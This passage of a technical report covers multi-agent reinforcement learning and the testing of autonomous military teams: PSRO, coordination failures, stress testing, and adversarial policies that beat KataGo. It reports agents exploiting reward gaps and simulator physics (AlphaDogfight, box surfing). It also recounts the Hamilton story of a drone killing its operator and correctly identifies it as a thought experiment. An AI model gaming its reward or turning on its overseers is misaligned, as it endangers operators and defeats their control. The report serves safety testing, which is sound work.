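2. Solve the table, for example by finding the equilibrium mixture for each side.
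3. Freeze those mixtures and train a new policy for each side as a best response to the other side's mixture.
4. Add the new policies to the table and repeat until they gain little or the computing budget runs out.

Suppose both sides in the tactics example begin with only attack. The best response is ambush, so the loop adds it. In the two-tactic table, ambush does better than attack whatever the enemy does, so the solution is always to ambush. The best response to ambush is outflank, so the loop adds that too. With all three tactics in the table, the solution is the ¼–½–¼ mixture. No new policy gains anything against it, so the loop stops.

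Self-play and fictitious self-play are special cases of policy-space response oracles (PSRO) that weight opponents by a fixed rule instead of calculating the weights. Self-play trains only against the newest opponent, while fictitious self-play weights all past opponents equally.

Lanctot and colleagues also measured how much policies depend on familiar opponents. They trained pairs of agents in a laser-tag game, then matched agents from separate training runs. With independent learning, the pair's combined score fell by 34% on one small map and 72% on another. With a faster approximation of PSRO, it fell by 5.5% and 15%.

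PSRO takes extra computing time because each best response needs its own training run, and 20 policies per side require 400 match-ups. The extra computation may not always be worthwhile, since Straka and colleagues cite a benchmark study in which a simpler learner, once carefully tuned, matched or beat PSRO.

### UC-PSRO and the drone swarm

*UC-PSRO* (Jiang, August 2026) applied the method to a simulated drone swarm. The project took its theme from a US Air Force request for software that generates courses of action for both sides, but the simulation's ranges, speeds and kill probabilities are all invented.

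In the main scenario, 25 Blue drones try to reach an objective that three fixed air-defence sites and three mobile interceptors protect, while two jammers block communications. Blue succeeds if at least 30% of its original drones are at the objective at the same time. UC-PSRO combines three ingredients:

- PSRO, in which both the drones and the interceptors learn. Red's reward is the negative of Blue's.
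- Training with randomly dropped radio links, so that drones learn to act on local information.
- A set of weights for the commander's priorities, such as speed and survival. The weights change every episode, so that a commander could later redirect the swarm without retraining it.

Jiang compared five controllers, training each learned one five times, and then repeated the comparison for the learned controllers. The table gives the success rates.

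| Blue controller | No links dropped | 75% dropped | Repeat, no links dropped | Repeat, 75% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 100% | 100% | – | – |
| MAPPO | 27% | 35% | 36% | 44% |
| MAPPO with dropped links in training | 35% | 62% | 71% | 89% |
| MAPPO with changing priorities | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Full UC-PSRO | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The full method almost never completed the mission, but PSRO may not be the cause. Changing priorities alone had already reduced success to almost zero, and Jiang did not test PSRO without them. The training budget was also small, with eight runs of the loop and 80 updates for each new policy, compared with 600 updates for the other learned controllers. Training with dropped links looks useful, although its success rate when no links were dropped was 35% in one set of runs and 71% in another that differed only in its random seeds.

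Jiang then froze a Blue policy and trained a new Red force to beat it. Red averaged −0.39 points against plain MAPPO and +0.24 against UC-PSRO, with standard deviations of 1.08 and 0.31 over 20 episodes. If anything, UC-PSRO was easier to exploit, but Jiang considers the difference inconclusive. Red's raw scores can help compare the two Blue policies, but they are not exploitabilities as defined above, which require the value of the game and cannot be negative.

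In an earlier version of the experiment, UC-PSRO had a tenfold advantage on this measure. The advantage disappeared after Jiang corrected the reward, which had led both Blue teams to avoid the objective. A low score for the exploiter is therefore hard to interpret without a check that the Blue team is attempting its mission.

### What these methods do not provide

Nobody can calculate an exact best response in a large simulator, so researchers train an opponent to approximate one. If this opponent gains 0.2 points more than the value of the game against a policy, the policy's exploitability is at least 0.2, but a better opponent might gain more. Timbers and colleagues tested a learned opponent on simple poker strategies whose exploitability they knew. Against a player who always calls, it found only 69% of the exploitability, while a search method built on poker knowledge found 99%. Against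 a random player, the learned opponent found 99% and the search method 65%. Testers should therefore try several kinds of opponent and keep the highest result, including when they train adversaries to attack a finished system.

Exploitability also does not measure how hard a weakness is to find. As Timbers and colleagues point out, a strong chess program that loses to one very clever line of play has the same exploitability as one that always resigns.

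In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium policy guarantees the value of the game, so it does not matter which one training finds. This no longer holds when there are more than two independent players or when the sides share some interests, because there may be many equilibria with different results. Bighashdel and colleagues warn that PSRO may capture only one of them. Even units on the same team may prepare for different equilibria.

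An equilibrium policy is also cautious. In the tactics example, the ¼–½–¼ mixture averages 0 against an enemy that always attacks, while always ambushing would average 2. An equilibrium policy makes a demanding practice opponent, but it poorly predicts the behavior of an enemy that follows doctrine or makes mistakes.

A real enemy's aims may also differ from those in the model. A Red commander who only needs to delay Blue for a day might give up the objective to save the force, while a zero-sum Red would value the objective exactly as much as Blue does. Jiang acknowledges this limitation and suggests a Stackelberg model, in which Blue commits to a plan first and Red responds according to its own interests, but someone would still have to specify those interests.

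The simulator also limits the enemy's options. Suppose a real enemy has long-range artillery that beats an ambush by 1 point and draws against the other two tactics. The artillery would average ¼ of a point against the supposedly unexploitable mixture. PSRO could not have found this weakness in a simulator without artillery.

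## Why team behaviour is hard to predict

Designers choose the simulator, reward, algorithm and opponents, but they often cannot tell in advance how the trained team will behave, for four main reasons. The reward may omit something the designer took for granted. Several conventions may work equally well, so separate training runs can produce incompatible teams. Units may face a combination of events that never came up in training. And when two automated forces meet, each reacts to the other, so the outcome depends on both policies.

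### Rewards that leave something out

A learning algorithm optimises only its reward, and Gross and colleagues point out that rewards rarely capture every safety requirement. If a risky manoeuvre earns slightly more reward than a safe one, and nothing in the simulator penalises the risk, training favours the risky one.

DARPA's AlphaDogfight contest in 2020 is a well-documented example. It pitted one simulated F-16 against another, so teamwork played no part. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe the rules that Lockheed Martin's entry trained under. An aircraft did damage simply by keeping its opponent inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, at a distance d of 500 to 3,000 feet. The damage per second was

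D = (3,000 − d) / 2,500

which is 0.2 at 2,500 feet and 1 at 500 feet. An aircraft lost when its health reached zero, either from gunfire or because it flew below 1,000 feet.

These rules make a head-on attack attractive. A perfectly aimed pass at a closing speed of 400 metres per second removes about 95% of the opponent's full health before the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other. The opponent can do the same, so the aircraft with slightly better aim wins.

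The Center for Public Integrity reported that the winning program, from Heron Systems, turned straight towards its enemy, fired and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. US pilots in training normally have to stay 500 feet apart and may not attack head-on. These limits prevent accidents, and they also make sense in combat, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris. The scoring rules that Pope and colleagues describe do not account for debris or penalise near misses.

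Heron's program scored 213 kills and suffered 16 losses against other programs before it beat the human pilot. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) credits its "aggressive and precise maneuvers", but quotes the programme manager, Dan Javorsek, calling the simulation a "limited environment". Every program received exact data on its opponent's position, which no real sensor provides. According to Verdict, Javorsek also warned that the winner might have been "latching onto some weird digital artefact".

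Lockheed's program lost the final to Heron's, possibly because of a training shortcut. Its designers had multiplied the health of both aircraft by ten in some of the training, so that longer fights would give it more practice at shooting. Position matters more in a long fight, and the program learned to break off inside about 800 feet to prepare for the next exchange, while Heron's kept attacking. Lockheed's program also received no data on its opponent's health, so it sometimes broke off from a nearly beaten opponent. Pope and colleagues only suspect this explanation, but it shows how a change meant to speed up learning could alter a program's tactics.

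Agents can also exploit a simulator's physics in ways its designers didn't expect. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of one to three agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. At each step, hiders gained 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them, while seekers scored the opposite. The agents got no reward for using objects, but the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. The seekers then learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let an agent push itself along without touching the ground, and a box it was gripping moved with it. Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team was "not expecting that to happen".

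A much more famous example describes a simulation that never took place. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference that a simulated drone had killed its operator for keeping it from attacking its targets. He said that when its designers made it lose points for this, it destroyed the operator's communication tower instead. The Air Force told The War Zone that it had run no such simulation. Hamilton then said that he "mis-spoke", according to Task & Purpose's *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation*. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo Australia, the conference's organiser described the story as a thought experiment from outside the military. The story illustrates how a reward could lead to unintended behaviour, but it is not evidence that any trained system has behaved this way.

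### Several conventions that work equally well

Suppose two unmanned vehicles meet head-on on a narrow track. Each must steer to its own left or right, and they choose at the same moment. If they make the same choice, they pass safely and score 1. Otherwise they collide and score 0.

If the partner goes left with probability p, going left scores p on average and going right scores 1 − p. At the start of training p is ½, so neither side is better. But chance soon makes one side slightly more common. Once p is 0.52, going left scores 0.52 and going right scores 0.48, so both vehicles learn to go left more often. This increases the advantage of going left, until they always do. Another training run, with different random numbers, may end with both always going right.

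Every run produces a team whose vehicles always pass each other safely. But there is only a 50% chance that two vehicles from different runs learned to pass on the same side. The table shows the success rates for three runs.

| | Vehicle from run A | Vehicle from run B | Vehicle from run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A (left) | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Run B (right) | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Run C (left) | 100% | 0% | 100% |

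A designer who tests each team alone sees only the results on the diagonal, which are all successes. Testing one mixed pair could also mislead, because A and C work perfectly together. Over many pairs from separate runs, half always pass safely and half always collide. Each vehicle drives well with its own partner, so these collisions are coordination failures.

Agreement becomes less likely when vehicles need to share more conventions or come from more separate runs. If two vehicles from separate runs need to agree on five independent two-way choices, such as which side to pass on and who goes first at a junction, they have a one in 32 chance of agreeing on all five. Four vehicles from four separate runs have a one in eight chance of all passing on the same side.

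### Coordination with unfamiliar partners

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of working with a partner one has never trained with. Researchers usually measure it by cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs, as in the table above. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) distinguishes cross-play from a harder test in which the partners were also trained by different methods.

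Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measured how well separately trained agents play together in Hanabi. In this cooperative card game, players cannot see their own cards and rely on each other's hints. The researchers trained 12 agents with one method, varying the network design and the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with their training partners, but only 2.52 with agents from other training runs, because they had learned different codes for hints. For example, one agent hinted a colour to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

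Hu and colleagues' remedy, Other-Play, randomly relabels features that make no difference to the game. In Hanabi, the two partners train with the colours swapped, so a code based on a particular colour stops working. This raised the cross-play average from 2.52 to 15.32. Adding a training task in which agents predict whether a card is playable raised it to 22.07. Other-Play also seemed to help agents play with people. Twenty board-game players averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent.

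Relabelling alone cannot solve the passing problem, because when left and right are swapped at random, either choice succeeds half the time. But suppose the vehicles can also both stop and wait for a person to guide them past, which is slow and scores 0.8. Stopping means the same thing after relabelling, so the vehicles would learn to stop in every run. They would score 0.2 points less with familiar partners, but they could also work with unfamiliar ones.

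Designers can write a rule for a convention as obvious as passing on the right, but they may not know which conventions a team has formed. *ConventionPlay* (2026) uses the cross-play table to identify them, and notes that an adaptive policy could follow several conventions depending on its partner. Agents can also agree on a convention during the task. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), they do so by establishing a shared focus of attention, which a new partner can recognise.

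### Mixing vendors and software versions

An armed force could create the passing problem by buying vehicles from several firms, or by updating only part of its fleet. Suppose a new software version, trained from scratch, passes on the opposite side from the old one. If a fraction f of the vehicles have the new version and they meet at random, the share of encounters that end in a collision is

2f(1 − f)

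The chance that two randomly chosen vehicles run different versions is 18% when a tenth of the fleet has the update and 50% when half does, and it returns to zero once every vehicle has it. A gradual rollout, normally the cautious way to introduce software, therefore creates the danger here. Continuing to train the old policy would probably preserve the convention, but engineers would still need to test the two versions together.

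*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to a mixture of vendors. The researchers wrote 22 versions of the same Other-Play method, differing in details such as network type and learning rate schedule, and trained eight policies with each. They discarded the half that performed too poorly with their own partners. Among the other 11 versions, policies scored an average of 4.89 with partners from separate runs of the same version and 4.85 with partners from different versions, a difference well within the margin of error.

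This is encouraging for a buyer who can make every vendor use the same coordination method, since the vendors may not need identical code. But the experiment covered only one game, one coordination method and one underlying learning algorithm. Real vendors might also use different rewards, sensors and algorithms. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) notes that policies may fail to cooperate even when only their random seeds differ, so a shared algorithm without something like Other-Play does not guarantee cooperation.

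### Combinations that never came up in training

A team practises only the situations it meets in training, and a larger team has many more possible situations. Suppose each of four aircraft independently loses its radio link on 1% of steps. All four lose their links at once on average in one step in 100 million, so a training run of 40 million steps will probably never include that situation.

In combat, one jammer could cut all four links at once, so the failures would not be independent, and a combination that almost never occurs in training could be common in use. Each aircraft might have learned in training to follow a teammate when it loses its own link, which works as long as one of them is leading. If all four lost their links, they would all try to follow and none would lead.

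Losses create unfamiliar situations too, because they change the size of the team. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes* (2026) reports that drone policies trained in larger teams performed poorly with fewer drones, and that policies trained in smaller teams also got worse. This does not happen in every task. The Swiss air-combat commanders were trained in three-against-three fights and still did well in larger ones.

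One remedy is to train with every team size, but small teams can still get too little practice. Each active drone adds one record per step to the training data. If teams of one to five drones come up equally often and their missions last equally long, five-drone teams supply a third of the records and single drones only 7%. A team's last surviving drone would then be in the situation with the least training data. The study's corrections for this include drawing small teams more often.

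Designers may also struggle to guess which changes will cause trouble. In the TABX battle simulator, teams did badly when their units had unfamiliar specifications. Lee and colleagues then varied one property at a time during training. Teams trained with varying health won far less often in later tests than teams trained with varying speed or damage. Lee and colleagues think this is because varying health changes the difficulty of a battle over a much wider range.

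### Two forces that react to each other

When both sides are automated, each side's actions become the other side's observations. Suppose two forces, Blue and Red, patrol a border. Blue sends 1.5 units for every Red unit it detects, and Red sends 0.6 for every Blue unit. Each full exchange multiplies the forces by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a chance encounter dies down. If a software update raises Red's response to 0.8, the factor becomes 1.2, and the forces grow about sixfold in ten exchanges.

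Blue's policy has not changed, and testing it against a scripted enemy that sends a fixed number of units would never reveal the problem. Real policies are far more complicated than a single multiplier, but whether an encounter escalates still depends on both sides' policies, and each side usually knows only its own.

During training, the two sides can also change each other's strategies. In hide-and-seek this produced six stages.

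1. Seekers chased and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million episodes, hiders built shelters from boxes.
3. About 75 million episodes later, seekers used ramps to climb in.
4. Another 10 million episodes later, hiders moved the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them in place.
5. After 380 million episodes in total, seekers used the locked ramps to climb onto boxes and surf.
6. Hiders learned to lock all the boxes before building a shelter.

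Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last. If they had stopped training at 200 million episodes, they would have had a defence that seemed complete but had an undetected weakness. The hiders' reward was also an unreliable guide. It kept falling even after they discovered the defence against surfing, probably because small teams often had too little time to lock every box.

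The sequence was surprising, but Baker and colleagues found it fairly robust as long as they varied the starting conditions. Less variation led to fewer stages. A designer could therefore have predicted box surfing from an earlier full-length run, unlike the choice of side in the passing example, which can differ every time.

Fixed policies also behave differently against different opponents. Lockheed's AlphaDogfight program switched between three flying styles, and the mix it used against a randomly moving opponent was very different from the mix it used against itself. It beat a human pilot 5–0, partly by exploiting his mistakes, but usually did not survive the first head-on exchange with Heron's program. A good record against people is therefore a poor guide to how a program will do against another automated aircraft. These were duels, so they provide no direct evidence about escalation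 between whole forces.

### New tactics and new hazards

Analysts want emergent behaviour because it may reveal a tactic that nobody has thought of. The hide-and-seek agents found some strategies that OpenAI says it did not know its simulator supported. A scripted force could hardly have produced them, because its programmers would have had to think of them first.

Safety engineers who check each unit separately can miss hazards that arise from how the units interact. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) found that existing international standards for service and industrial robots cover the safety of individual robots but not of swarms. It also describes how a fault in one robot can spread through its neighbours and become a hazard for the whole group, for example by blocking an important route.

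Heron's head-on attack could be a tactic or a hazard, depending on the aircraft. Thirteen kills for every loss might be a good trade for a cheap uncrewed aircraft, even with some risk from debris, but the same behaviour could be unacceptable with a pilot on board. Pope and colleagues suggest that their program's more careful style would suit situations where self-preservation matters most.

As with the simulated aircraft that waited at the exact edge of missile range, an analyst could check whether the head-on attack depends on the simulator's rules. The analyst would add debris, collision penalties and sensor errors, then train again. Engineers preparing a policy for a real aircraft need to find such unexpected behaviour before the first flight.

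### Unpredictable in principle, or only expensive to predict?

People sometimes call a behaviour "emergent" to mean that nobody could predict it, even with complete knowledge of the individual units. If that were true of the behaviour of trained teams, more testing would be of limited use.

A simulation of military forces can produce the same result again if engineers control the code, the hardware and every source of randomness, because a simulator is a computer program. *GzDRL* (2026) demonstrates this for a task in which an agent learns to hover. Five training runs with the same seed produced identical policies at every checkpoint. With different seeds, the final scores had a standard deviation of about 7% of the average. The task had only one agent, but adding more would not, in principle, make a program less repeatable.

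In practice, repeating a run exactly takes care. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) reports that its seed setting did not control the software's main sources of randomness, so nobody can reproduce an individual run exactly from its seed. Pope and colleagues found that identical networks with identical inputs gave slightly different outputs on different graphics processors. The differences were around one part in a million, but the program acted 50 times per simulated second, and the differences sometimes grew enough to turn a win into a loss. The researchers dealt with this by truncating the program's inputs and outputs to fewer decimal places.

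The claim is more plausible for real operations, where nobody can measure the starting conditions exactly. If a small error doubles every second, it grows about a millionfold in 20 seconds. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only ten seconds. An enemy can also make itself unpredictable by choosing its tactics at random.

But assurance requires knowing how often a team fails and under what conditions, and rarely requires predicting every move. The rate and conditions of failure can be predictable even when individual outcomes are not. In the passing example, nobody can tell before training which side the vehicles will choose, but anyone who understands the problem can predict that half of the mixed pairs will collide.

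Such predictions can take a lot of computation when there is no simple formula. Wolski and colleagues trained 176 policies at up to nine hours each, or as much as 1,584 hours of graphics-processor time, to answer one question about one game. Trials that use less computation may give the wrong answer. Hide-and-seek agents that learned from smaller batches of data never reached the fourth stage, let alone box surfing.

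The evidence therefore suggests that predicting emergent behaviour takes a lot of testing, at least at the level of detail that assurance needs. But even unlimited testing would not make up for weapons or enemy policies that nobody has modelled. Within the simulator, testers have to choose which of a huge number of cases to run first. They could start with cases where teammates' value estimates differ.

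## Testing a trained team by searching for failures

The simplest way to test a trained team is to run it in many randomly drawn battles and count the failures. This works well when failures are common. The Swiss air-combat team lost 70 of its 1,000 fights, which is enough to estimate the rate and look for patterns. But 1,000 battles have only a 1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 battles.

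### What a clean record proves

If a tester sees no failures in n independent battles, the 95% upper bound on the team's failure rate is about 3/n. A team that fails with probability p in each battle has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of no failures in n battles, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. At any higher failure rate, the tester would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

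A run of 1,000 battles without a failure thus bounds the failure rate at 0.3%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 battles without a failure, or 64 hours at OpSim's 1.3 battles per second. One failure in n battles raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester would then need about 474,000 battles in total. If engineers retrain the team to fix the fault, the team has a new policy and the tester must start counting battles from zero.

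Flight tests cannot get close to such numbers. The X-62A made 27 intercepts in eight flights, so 300,000 would take about 89,000 flights at that rate.

The bound also holds only for the kind of battles the tester sampled. If all 300,000 battles used the same scripted enemy, the bound applies only to that enemy. If radio links failed independently in the tests, the bound is of little use for predicting how often the team would fail against an enemy whose jammer cuts every link at once. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, conclude that testing alone cannot rule out rare failures, which is one reason researchers also try to prove properties of a policy over all states.

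### Search-based testing

Search-based testing looks for bad scenarios instead of waiting for them to occur by chance. The tester chooses what to vary, such as the starting positions, and defines a fitness function that measures how close each run came to failure. A program then searches for the scenarios with the worst results.

A common choice is a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. Gross and colleagues used this version on small cooperative teams:

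1. Draw 200 random sets of starting positions.
2. Run an episode from each and record the team's reward. A lower reward counts as higher fitness.
3. Keep the two scenarios with the lowest rewards as parents.
4. Make new scenarios by taking each coordinate from one parent or the other, then randomly shifting about a tenth of the coordinates.
5. Return to step 2 with the new scenarios.

In a task where four agents had to cover four landmarks without colliding, the genetic search raised the share of failing episodes from 5% to 27%. In another, where a knight and a wizard fought off zombies, the search made almost no difference. It controlled only the agents' starting positions, and the program randomized everything else in each run. Those positions explained 0.4% of the variation in reward, so the search was mostly selecting runs that went badly by chance.

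Combat simulators involve a lot of this kind of luck. If a fighter is shot down by a cannon burst that had an 80% chance of hitting, its starting position may not be the cause. A tester can run each scenario several times and average the results, which takes more computing time. Alternatively, the search can control the random seed too, but then it may find failures that depend on one exact sequence of random outcomes.

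A search that builds new scenarios from its most successful ones tends to find the same failure repeatedly, but engineers usually find a few different faults more useful than many examples of one. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) describes INDAGO-Nexus, which looks for scenarios that are likely to fail and also differ from one another. Its tests covered a self-driving car, a walking humanoid and a parking agent, all of which act alone.

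### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way a system can fail, whereas a search for the worst scenario may return something implausible, such as six sensors failing in the same second. The method treats the search as a decision problem in which a second learning algorithm controls the environment to make the tested system fail. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes this process.

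1. The search algorithm, or solver, chooses disturbances for the next time step. For a team of aircraft, these might be gusts, sensor errors or lost messages.
2. The simulator applies them and lets the tested system act.
3. The simulator returns the probability of those disturbances and whether a failure has occurred.
4. The solver receives a reward based on both, and learns which disturbances to try next.

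If xₜ is the disturbance at step t and sₜ is the state, the solver looks for the sequence that maximises

Σₜ log P(xₜ | sₜ), provided that the run ends in E

where E is the set of states that count as failures. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) gives collisions and near misses as examples for a self-driving car. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. Suppose a single gust with a probability of 1 in 1,000 causes a collision, and so do three sensor errors in a row with a probability of 1 in 20 each. The gust scores −6.9 and the errors score −9.0, so the solver prefers the gust.

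Most early attempts end without a failure, so the solver needs a measure of how close each one came. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) explains that the standard reward subtracts the miss distance, such as the smallest distance between two aircraft. The paper's own version also accounts for the failure's severity.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, a civil aviation system that tells pilots how to avoid a mid-air collision, and found several categories of near collision. The results became part of the certification case that led RTCA, a US aviation standards body, to accept the system. The researchers also compared ACAS X with its predecessor, TCAS, using a version of the method that tests one system relative to another. An armed force could test a software update the same way, by searching for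 situations that the old policy handles and the new one does not.

In another variant, the solver controls only the simulator's random seed. This may suit commercial wargames, which often hide their internal state. But every variant requires someone to supply the probabilities. Engineers can measure how often a sensor fails, but nobody has a reliable probability that an enemy commander will send two aircraft around the left flank.

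### Opponents trained to beat a fixed policy

When an enemy causes the failures, testers can freeze the team's policy and train an opponent to beat it. The best-known results come from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their adversary played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network to predict replies, but could not read the network's weights. As the adversary improved, it faced later versions of KataGo and versions that searched more deeply before each move.

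Training the first adversary used 0.13% as much compute as training KataGo. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that played without searching ahead, by getting it to end the game while behind on points. This attack depended on the scoring rules used for computer Go, so the failure was partly a mismatch between those rules and KataGo's policy. The researchers blocked the attack with a hand-written rule about when KataGo could pass, then trained another adversary.

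The next adversary exploited a deeper weakness by luring KataGo into building a ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. It won over 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Yet human amateurs could easily beat this adversary, because it had learned almost nothing about Go beyond one way to defeat players like KataGo. The adversary's win rate is a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability, and no number of games against strong conventional players would have suggested that KataGo was so exploitable.

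KataGo is clearly strong in ordinary play. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1, but only with a two-stone head start in each game, as The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and newly trained adversaries beat all of them.

- KataGo's developer added examples of the ring attack to its training. The new version never lost to the original adversary, but after further training, which took 8% of the computation spent on the defence, the adversary won 92% of games.
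- The researchers alternated between training the attacker and the defender for nine rounds. A fresh adversary then won 81% of games using less than 5% of the defender's computation.
- They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, a different design. *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, reports that the original ring attack still worked.

The nine rounds had some benefit. *Iterated adversarial training*, another page from the project, reports that the fresh adversary's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the defender examined 4,096 positions per move instead of 512. However, the last adversary from the nine rounds still won 42% of games when the defender examined 65,536 positions per move.

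A failed attack is weak evidence of safety. Three of the adversaries in the nine rounds did poorly against the defenders they trained on, but the final adversary beat those same defenders. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier three had got stuck during training. Testers therefore need to train several adversaries from different starting points before treating a low win rate as good evidence that a team is safe.

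Studies of other games support this. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), trained opponents still found weaknesses in fighting-game policies that had trained against learning opponents, although policies trained in single-player mode were generally easier to exploit. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compared card-game agents that were closely matched when they played each other, but whose results differed by 28 percentage points against an opponent trained to beat them. Each figure came from one training run, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, two military teams with similar win rates could also differ a lot in how easily an enemy could learn to beat them.

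Training a whole opponent takes a lot of computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that takes less. It leaves the players unchanged and searches for game situations in which the tested policy does badly.

Testing how a policy works with teammates needs a different approach, because an agent trained to lower the score will sabotage the mission if it replaces a member of the team. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), every tested policy scored zero in a coin-collecting game because the hostile partner refused to collect coins, so the test revealed nothing about the policies. The paper instead limits the adversary to behaviour that would make sense with some partner. One policy that scored 240 with its training partner scored 4.6 with such an adversary. This test is useful for a force that buys vehicles from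 several firms, since a competent vehicle from another firm is a much more likely partner than a saboteur.

### From failures to a failure rate

A search is designed to find battles in which the team fails, so the battles it runs are not typical of those the team will meet. If it finds 500 failures in 2,000 battles, 25% should not be taken as the team's failure rate.

A tester can correct for this by weighting each failure. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in real use and q(x) its probability in the tests. The estimated failure rate over n tests is

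(1/n) Σ p(xₖ) / q(xₖ), summed over the failed tests k

Suppose an enemy jams communications in 1% of real battles, and a tester runs 1,000 battles with jamming and 1,000 without. The team fails in 200 of the battles with jamming and one of the battles without. The raw failure rate is about 10%. Each failure with jamming has a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, and the failure without jamming has a weight of 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98. The weights add up to 5.98 over 2,000 battles, so the corrected rate is about 0.3%. The one failure without jamming accounts for a third of this estimate, and a second would have raised it to 0.4%.

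The correction works only if the tester knows both probabilities and q is above zero wherever the team could fail. A genetic algorithm chooses each generation of scenarios from the results of the previous one, so its q is hard to work out. With a trained opponent, p is unknown because nobody knows how likely an enemy is to discover the same attack. Adaptive stress testing calculates the probability of each failure it finds, but the total failure rate also includes the probabilities of the failures it missed.

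Programmes can use random battles to estimate how often the team fails under stated conditions, and searches to find failures for engineers to study and repair. If engineers retrain the team on those failures, they need new scenarios to measure whether it improved, since the Go defenders also did well against attacks they had already met.

### DisQ and the Q-value gap

Searching still takes many simulated battles, most of which end without a failure. Gross and colleagues at Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, developed a method that skips some of these battles. The method, DisQ (short for "disagreeing Q-values"), uses the estimates that agents make before an episode begins.

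Agents trained by Q-learning on a shared reward should expect roughly the same return from the same situation. If one expects 100 points and its partner expects 20, at least one of them is probably wrong, and they may be about to act on incompatible plans. For each agent i, DisQ takes the value of its best action given its observation oᵢ:

Qᵢᵐᵃˣ = max Qᵢ(oᵢ, a), over the actions a

It then adds up the differences between all pairs of agents:

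D(s) = Σ |Qᵢᵐᵃˣ − Qⱼᵐᵃˣ|, over all pairs i < j

Three agents that expect 10, 12 and 17 points in a state s have a distance D(s) of 2 + 7 + 5 = 14. A state has a Q-value gap if D(s) is greater than a threshold λ (lambda). Larger teams tend to have larger distances because they have more pairs of agents, which is one reason λ has to be set separately for each team.

To calibrate λ, the tester runs 25 ordinary episodes, records D at the start of each, and sets λ at the 90th percentile of those values. About one starting state in ten should then exceed λ, but 25 episodes are too few to fix that share precisely. When the researchers repeated the calibration many times, the share of states selected usually fell between 4% and 25%. A stricter threshold would need many more calibration episodes.

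The selection loop is short.

1. Generate a starting state, either at random or with a genetic algorithm.
2. Run each agent's network once to get its Q-values, and calculate D.
3. If D is greater than λ, run the episode and record the result.
4. Otherwise discard the state without simulating it. In a genetic search, also give it the worst possible fitness, so that it has no offspring.

The researchers tested DisQ in four simple environments. In Simple Spread, two to six agents cover landmarks without colliding. In Speaker Listener, one agent knows the target but cannot move, so it has to direct another agent there. In Coin Collector, two agents gather coins on a grid. The fourth environment is the game with the knight, the wizard and the zombies. In each environment, the researchers tested teams whose agents shared one network and teams whose agents had separate networks. Each method was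 limited to 1,000 episodes per run, and the researchers repeated each run 25 times. They counted an episode as a failure if its reward was as low as those in about the worst 5% of random tests of the same team.

The table shows what share of the episodes that each method ran were failures.

| Task | Networks | Random | Genetic | Random with DisQ | Genetic with DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker Listener | Separate | 5.0% | 10.8% | 11.4% | 22.7% |
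| Speaker Listener | Shared | 5.0% | 8.0% | 10.9% | 18.2% |
| Simple Spread, 2 agents | Separate | 5.0% | 15.0% | 8.5% | 20.3% |
| Simple Spread, 4 agents | Shared | 5.0% | 27.2% | 7.0% | 26.4% |
| Simple Spread, 3 agents | Shared | 5.0% | 20.7% | 3.4% | 5.9% |
| Coin Collector | Separate | 5.6% | 6.7% | 5.2% | 4.9% |
| Knight, wizard and zombies | Separate | 5.9% | 6.4% | 5.9% | 5.5% |

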